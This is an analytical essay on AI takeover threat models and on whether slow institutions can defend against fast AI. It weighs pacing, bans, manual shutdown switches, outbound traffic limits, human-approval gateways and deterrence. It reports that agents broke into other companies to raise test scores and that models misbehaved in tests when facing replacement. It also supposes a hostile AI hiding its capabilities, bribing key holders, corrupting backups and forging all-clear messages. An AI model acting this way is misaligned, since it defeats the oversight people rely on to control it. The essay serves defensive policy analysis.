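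In *The Politics of Speed*, United Nations University rector Tshilidzi Marwala describes how a war could start by accident. One country's AI estimates a 70% chance that a rival will attack and puts the country's forces on a defensive footing. The rival's AI classifies this as preparation for an attack and responds the same way, which seems to confirm the first AI's estimate. Marwala warns of "flash wars" that begin before a diplomat can pick up a phone. He offers no data, but trading programs reacted to one another's trades in much the same way during the Flash Crash.

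If each side answers the other's last move with one that is 50% larger, the tenth answer is about 58 times as large as the original move. Leaders have ten days to talk before that point if each answer takes a day, but only ten seconds if each takes a second. If each answer is instead half as large as the move before it, the exchange dies out at any speed.

Marwala wants governments to slow their systems down deliberately, for instance by limiting how far a model can update itself without human oversight and by requiring a person to approve or supervise important actions. Another possible remedy, based on the calculation, is to limit how automated systems may respond to an attack. A system that only disconnects its owner's machines gives a rival little reason to respond. One that strikes back at the apparent source of an attack is much more dangerous, because a hostile AI could, for example,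 route its attack through Chinese computers and leave American and Chinese systems fighting each other.

### Faster deliberation and a stronger executive

AI could also help people decide faster while leaving the decision to them. In the earlier example of a weekly cabinet, an AI that wrote papers in minutes would cut the average age of the information behind a decision from six and a half days to four and a half. Most of the remaining delay would be the wait for the next meeting. If the cabinet also met daily, the average would fall to a day and a half.

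Faster drafting helps most where drafting is the slowest step, as it was with Britain's coronavirus bill. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write laws, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%.

Forecasting could save more time in negotiations. In the earlier calculation with 27 governments, suppose an AI could predict objections well enough to raise each government's chance of accepting a text from 95% to 99%. All 27 would then accept about 76% of the time, and the average time to agreement would fall from about 16 months to about five. Some evidence suggests that AI can find wording people like. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that members of British discussion groups preferred an AI mediator's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The advantage was modest, though, and governments have far more at stake than those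 groups did.

Using AI for advice also requires trusting it. Johnson cites Stuart Russell's warning that a system which selects what decision-makers see has power over them, even if they make every decision themselves. If most governments used the same model, one fault could mislead all of them at once.

A leader with such help might also need fewer people. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on presidential power, warns that human limitations constrained every earlier expansion of that power and that AI removes those limitations. A president can read only so much and supervise only so many officials, who can object, leak a plan or resign. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but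 the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. An AI that simply obeyed would have dismissed the prosecutor without the resignations or the outcry.

An AI might refuse an illegal order, but whoever controls its training could remove that tendency, and a government can switch to another supplier. It would be safer for the law to require named people to approve any serious use of force or emergency power, and to give courts and legislators their own access to the records. Courts and legislators may also need AI help. If AI made only the president's staff ten times as fast, judges and legislators would be reviewing decisions long after they had taken effect.

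### Defences that do not need to be clever

Some of the most useful defences involve no judgement. A data diode, for example, lets data travel in only one direction. Nuclear plants use data diodes to send readings out while making it physically impossible for commands to come back in through the same link. The diode makes no decisions that an AI could influence, although an AI might persuade an employee to bypass it.

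Limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic can increase the time needed to copy an AI model to another site from minutes to days, which gives people time to investigate. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025 to make its models' weights harder to steal. A low limit is practical only where little data needs to leave, and it does not stop a model from sending short commands to other computers.

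People can also make an AI wait for them. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a gateway that would check each action and allow it, alter it, block it or pause it for a person to review. Their target for ordinary cases is under a tenth of a second. Nobody has tested the design, but a pause would remove the time pressure, because an agent that can't continue until someone answers gains nothing from thinking quickly. This would not work against an AI running on computers that the defenders don't control.

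Simple defences fail if people leave them switched off or set them up badly. In three of Anthropic's incidents, the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In the AISI incident, the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access so that the agents would have the same tools as a real attacker. Businesses face a similar choice, since an agent that can't reach the internet is safer but can't book a flight or update a website.

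## Whether slow coordination can still protect people

An institution that reacts too slowly to stop a threat can still defeat it by acting beforehand. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, normally meets once a year. Its campaign eradicated smallpox, even though the disease passed from one person to the next in about two weeks and could go through roughly 26 rounds of infection between meetings.

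### How slow institutions beat smallpox

The World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959 and began a much larger programme in 1967, when the disease was still infecting at least ten million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

Attempts to vaccinate everybody against smallpox had failed in several countries because teams kept missing people. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, didn't have enough vaccine for everybody. He asked missionaries over the radio where they had seen cases, and his team vaccinated the people around each case and in the places the infection would probably reach next. This became known as ring vaccination. Smallpox disappeared from the region within months, although vaccinators had reached fewer than half the people there.

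The method worked because vaccination within about three days of exposure usually prevented the disease, and symptoms took around 12 days to appear. If each patient infects five others, one case leads to 3,125 new cases in the fifth round, about ten weeks later. If a team prevents 90% of those infections, each patient infects half a person on average, and the outbreak dies out.

Local teams had to act within days, but they didn't need a vote in Geneva for each outbreak. Governments had already done the slow work of paying for the programme, training staff and producing a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat. The argument from speed is right that the Assembly was slower than the virus, but local teams could act on decisions it had already made.

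Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication, though. It caused an obvious rash, had no animal hosts, and left survivors immune. A country whose first campaign failed could also try again, because smallpox could not defeat it permanently. Above all, a virus does not plan, whereas an adversary that does might start outbreaks in a hundred cities at once to exhaust the vaccinators, or wait until the campaign was over. Waiting could help the adversary because countries stopped routine vaccination once smallpox was gone, so most people alive today have no protection against it.

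Even an enemy that adapts without planning can defeat a slow campaign. The World Health Organization set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up the worldwide goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had evolved resistance to DDT, an insecticide. The smallpox campaign shows that slow institutions can sometimes be useful against fast threats, but it is weak evidence that they could beat an intelligent one.

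### Slowing development

Governments could gain time by slowing AI progress. A slowdown before the first warning sign gives people longer to prepare, and one after it gives them longer to respond.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and over 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier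 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that companies and governments will be too late if they start this work during a crisis.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said development might have to slow down so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had paused its own model training because of the break-ins. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

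Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company that finished a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

A wait of this kind matters most when progress is fastest. Suppose a company uses its current model to help build the next one in eight months, and each new model halves the time needed for its successor, to four months, then two, then one. Four new models would take 15 months. If the company had to wait three months before using each of the first three, and stopped work in the meantime, the four would take 24 months, and the last step would take four months instead of one. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep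 working with the older model during each wait.

Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has estimated the effect with a more detailed model. A wait of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout. The company has also put off the main training run for its next model by six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this adds a delay of only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. He says that all the estimates for the waits are very uncertain.

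Two extra months would be enough time to pass an emergency statute but not an ordinary law. They could also give testers time to find problems before a model starts work on its successor. In *AI 2027*, a 90-day wait would have kept Agent-4 out of AI research until about December, after the evidence against it had appeared in September.

The proposal's main weakness is that it needs a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that the United States had passed no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. Even if Congress took up a bill in January 2027 and passed it as quickly as the Dodd-Frank Act, the wait would not start until February 2028, which is later than Lifland expects AI to replace human researchers. Companies could start the wait sooner voluntarily, but they could also end it at any time.

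A hostile AI might avoid the 90-day wait by hiding its abilities, so that its developer didn't class it as significantly more capable. The wait would also restrict only work on future models, so an AI that was allowed to do other jobs could use the time to look for money, computers or human helpers.

### Objections to a slowdown

President Trump's adviser David Sacks thinks AI companies should slow down voluntarily if they are worried. In September, he wrote that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He opposed suspending antitrust law to let them coordinate, saying this would allow them to "form a cartel". He also opposed a government approval system, because companies already have to pay for harm their products cause.

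Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a weaker one to prevent an AI takeover. Nobody could collect damages once a takeover became irreversible, and a company that expects this has less reason to fear being sued.

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies want because smaller rivals can't afford them. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. This is a reasonable objection to requiring audits of every model, but it has less force against the waiting period, which would apply only to the most advanced models.

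In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly answers this objection in his second essay, where he proposes letting the government block the training or release of a dangerous model.

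Other critics doubt that a slowdown could happen. "Zero chance there will be a slowdown," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, adding that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk has since backed Amodei's September call, although he gave up nothing by doing so.

The most common political objection to slowing down AI is competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). The Chinese experts in the same article saw both the calls for a slowdown and the calls to press on as ways of containing China. In December, Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

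Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could slow its AI research and still stay ahead of China. Its research lead is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much AI computing power, and he thinks that advantage would take years to disappear. This is a good argument for a delay of a few months. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead would last, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

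### The case for prohibition

Under a ban on superintelligence, inspectors would have to act faster than the people trying to build a dangerous system, rather than faster than the system itself. People need months to assemble chips and a power supply. Someone who expects a hostile AI to leave only hours to respond therefore has a strong reason to prefer a ban to any emergency plan.

Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence immediately instead of waiting for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Lifland and his colleagues want a pause followed by a deal with China. If the talks failed, they would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people,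 while insisting that companies keep building smarter AI (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

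The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knows. If researchers need one more year, a ban lasting decades would waste a great deal, but if they need 20, a 90-day wait would achieve little.

A worldwide ban would also take a long time to arrange. Even New START, with only two parties, took 21 months. AI systems built before the ban would remain in use, and a hostile one could help people hide a banned project or write persuasive arguments for repeal. But the AI would have to work through people, who are slower and easier to catch.

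### Systems that are hard to seize

Governments and companies can also make takeover harder without slowing AI. Gruetzemacher argues that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligence if their defences depend on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. For example, every large power plant could have a shutdown switch that only a person on site can operate, and restarting the plant could require two people with physical keys. An AI couldn't reach the switch through a network, so it would have to fool or recruit somebody, which is less certain to work and more likely to attract attention.

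He also suggests that robots should stop unless they regularly receive a coded permission from computers under human control. If each robot needed a new permission every 24 hours and the renewal times were spread evenly, withholding the code would stop half of them within 12 hours and all of them within a day. People would not need to find or fight the robots.

Manual controls helped three Ukrainian electricity companies recover from a serious attack in December 2015, when hackers took over their control systems and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent workers to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because they still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them.

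Backups that an attacker can't reach are as useful against a fast attack as a slow one. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya wiped nearly all the servers that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. The servers had been backing one another up, so the copies were lost too. Maersk recovered because a power cut had disconnected one server in Ghana before the attack. A company could get the same protection deliberately by keeping a copy offline, which takes days to arrange but can be done before an attack.

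Other measures take much longer. A large replacement grid transformer can take two years or more to arrive. The average car on American roads is nearly 13 years old, so a lock required only in new vehicles would take more than a decade to reach most cars. Gruetzemacher admits that compiling a full list of necessary safeguards would take significant resources, and that it is unclear which organisation could do it. Many of the measures would also have limited effect unless most countries adopted them.

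A more capable adversary would look for badly installed safeguards. It could corrupt backups for months before attacking, or bribe the people who hold the keys. It might also break the codes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen note that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it doesn't defeat those standards today. Still, the discovery is a reason to trust a physical switch more than a coded permission, because the permission is secure only while certain mathematical problems stay hard.

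Resilience is politically easier than a slowdown because it is useful even if no AI ever attempts a takeover. Jackson argues that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the cost of accidents. A country that gained $100 billion from AI and lost $40 billion to accidents would be worse off than one that gained $80 billion and lost $10 billion. Ministers who dismiss the risk of a takeover could therefore still vote for manual switches.

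### Deterring an AI that plans

Unlike a virus, an AI that plans might be deterred. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, continuing under human control at 60, and a failed attempt at zero. It should attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 60%.

Suppose also that the AI's plan has five steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success. The plan would succeed about 77% of the time, so the AI would try. If better defences cut each step to 85%, the plan would succeed only about 44% of the time, and the AI would do better to leave people alone. None of the defences has to be reliable by itself, since each one in this example would still fail 85% of the time.

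Deterrence works only if the AI has something to lose. If it expected its developer to delete it next month, carrying on might be worth only ten points, and a 44% chance would look attractive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Such a promise costs little and can take effect at once, but it helps only if the AI believes it and cares about being preserved.

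An AI must also believe that people would really resist. People could credibly threaten to shut down the grid if they had reserves of food and backup power, but those reserves could take years to build.

A patient AI might respond to deterrence by waiting. If its chance of success is 44% now and will be 80% in two years, better defences have only postponed the attempt. The delay still helps if people use it to find the AI or to improve their defences faster than the AI improves its plan.

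Some AI systems might not weigh the risks carefully. OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies to get a higher test score, according to Axios. Deterrence is least reliable against reckless systems, but their recklessness also makes them easier to notice.

### Responding without a central decision

People often act before their governments do. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare neighbouring American areas with different Covid-19 rules in spring 2020. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions explained only seven of those, and most people stayed at home because they were afraid.

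Computer operators can also act without waiting to be asked. Before OpenAI made the request, Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials that OpenAI's agents were using. This kind of response needs no vote, and an adversary can't stop it by bribing or deceiving one official.

How well independent action works depends on how many operators have to take part. If 10,000 operators each have a 30% chance of disconnecting within an hour, about 3,000 will do so and may save their own systems, but the AI would still have the other 7,000. If each captured machine would otherwise lead to the capture of five more, operators have to protect over 80% of machines before the AI's spread starts to shrink. Independent action is therefore better at preserving hospitals and power stations than at eliminating an AI that has already spread.

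Disconnecting computers can get in the way of a joint response. When the Morris worm spread through the early internet in November 1988, many administrators disconnected their computers. This protected some machines but cut the administrators off from emails that explained how to remove the worm. Operators who disconnect would need another way to communicate, such as radio.

Engineers would also need permission to disconnect a profitable service on a suspicion, because an engineer who does so may lose her job and her employer may owe its customers money. A company can give its engineers this authority in an afternoon, but changing contracts and liability law could take a year or more. Staff also need months of practice working without the network, because those who have never done it will be reluctant to disconnect.

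A capable AI could forge an official message saying that the danger had passed, or cause so many false alarms that operators stopped disconnecting. It could also give most operators no reason to act in the first place. People stayed at home in 2020 because they knew about the virus, but a quiet takeover might not alarm anyone.

### Preparation is slow too

All these measures have to be ready before the attack, so critics can apply the argument from speed to the preparation too. Somebody has to foresee the danger and persuade others to pay for protection, which also takes months or years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The hobbits struggle to get him to move before an army cuts down his forest.

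*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that waiting for full evidence will often be "woefully inadequate" because protective measures take time to develop. It recommends that the US government write contingency plans for AI emergencies and rehearse them regularly with companies. But plans can give false confidence. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then suffered badly from Covid-19.

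An adversary can also study the preparations. France spent much of the 1930s building the Maginot Line, a chain of fortresses along its border with Germany. The fortresses were strong and their location was public knowledge, so in 1940 the main German force went around them through the Ardennes forest. An AI that had read every published emergency plan could similarly look for an attack that the plans don't cover.

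This reply is persuasive against preparations that need a treaty or a correct prediction of the attack, but weaker against the many that need neither. A utility can keep its manual switches without another country's agreement, and the switches work whether an AI, a criminal or a software bug caused the problem.

Some defences work even when the attacker has studied them. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Unannounced inspections have a similar advantage, because an AI that knows inspectors visit one in ten data centres each week still doesn't know which ones to avoid. Defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance, such as a secret list of warning signs, are more likely to fail.

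Imperfect preparations can be enough if the likely losses or risks of an attack deter the AI. The Maginot Line pushed the Germans onto a riskier route, where Allied bombers could have attacked the long traffic jams their columns formed, but the Germans took the risk and won. Raising the risk is enough only if the adversary has a tolerable alternative to attacking, or if the defenders are ready to exploit the risks it takes.

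### Are people in the gorillas' position?

People who prepare well but always react too slowly to an AI are arguably in the same position as animals, which rely on defences they evolved earlier. When wolves approach, musk oxen form a ring around their calves with their horns facing outwards. This works well against wolves, but it made the herds easy targets for hunters with rifles. Unlike the hunters, the oxen could not change their tactics during the hunt. People who could only carry out old plans against an AI that kept devising new ones would have the same disadvantage.

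The other answer is that people can prepare for an enemy that doesn't exist yet. Musk oxen never chose their defence, and they could not imagine rifles before they met one or design something better after the first hunt. Unlike gorillas, which had no influence over the evolution of humans, people can also decide how powerful their enemy will be, what it will be connected to, and whether to build it at all.

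The second answer is better while people still control the chips, power stations and factories that an AI needs. During that time, an AI's faster reactions are only one influence on the outcome, and probably not the most important. The first answer becomes more accurate as people hand over that control, or if an attack gets past every defence they prepared. Their fate would then depend on the AI's goals, as the fate of gorillas depends on human goals.

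Musk oxen had no way to plan for rifles. People could plan for a hostile AI, but they might still fail to agree on a plan until it was too late. In that case they would fare no better than the musk oxen, despite their greater abilities.
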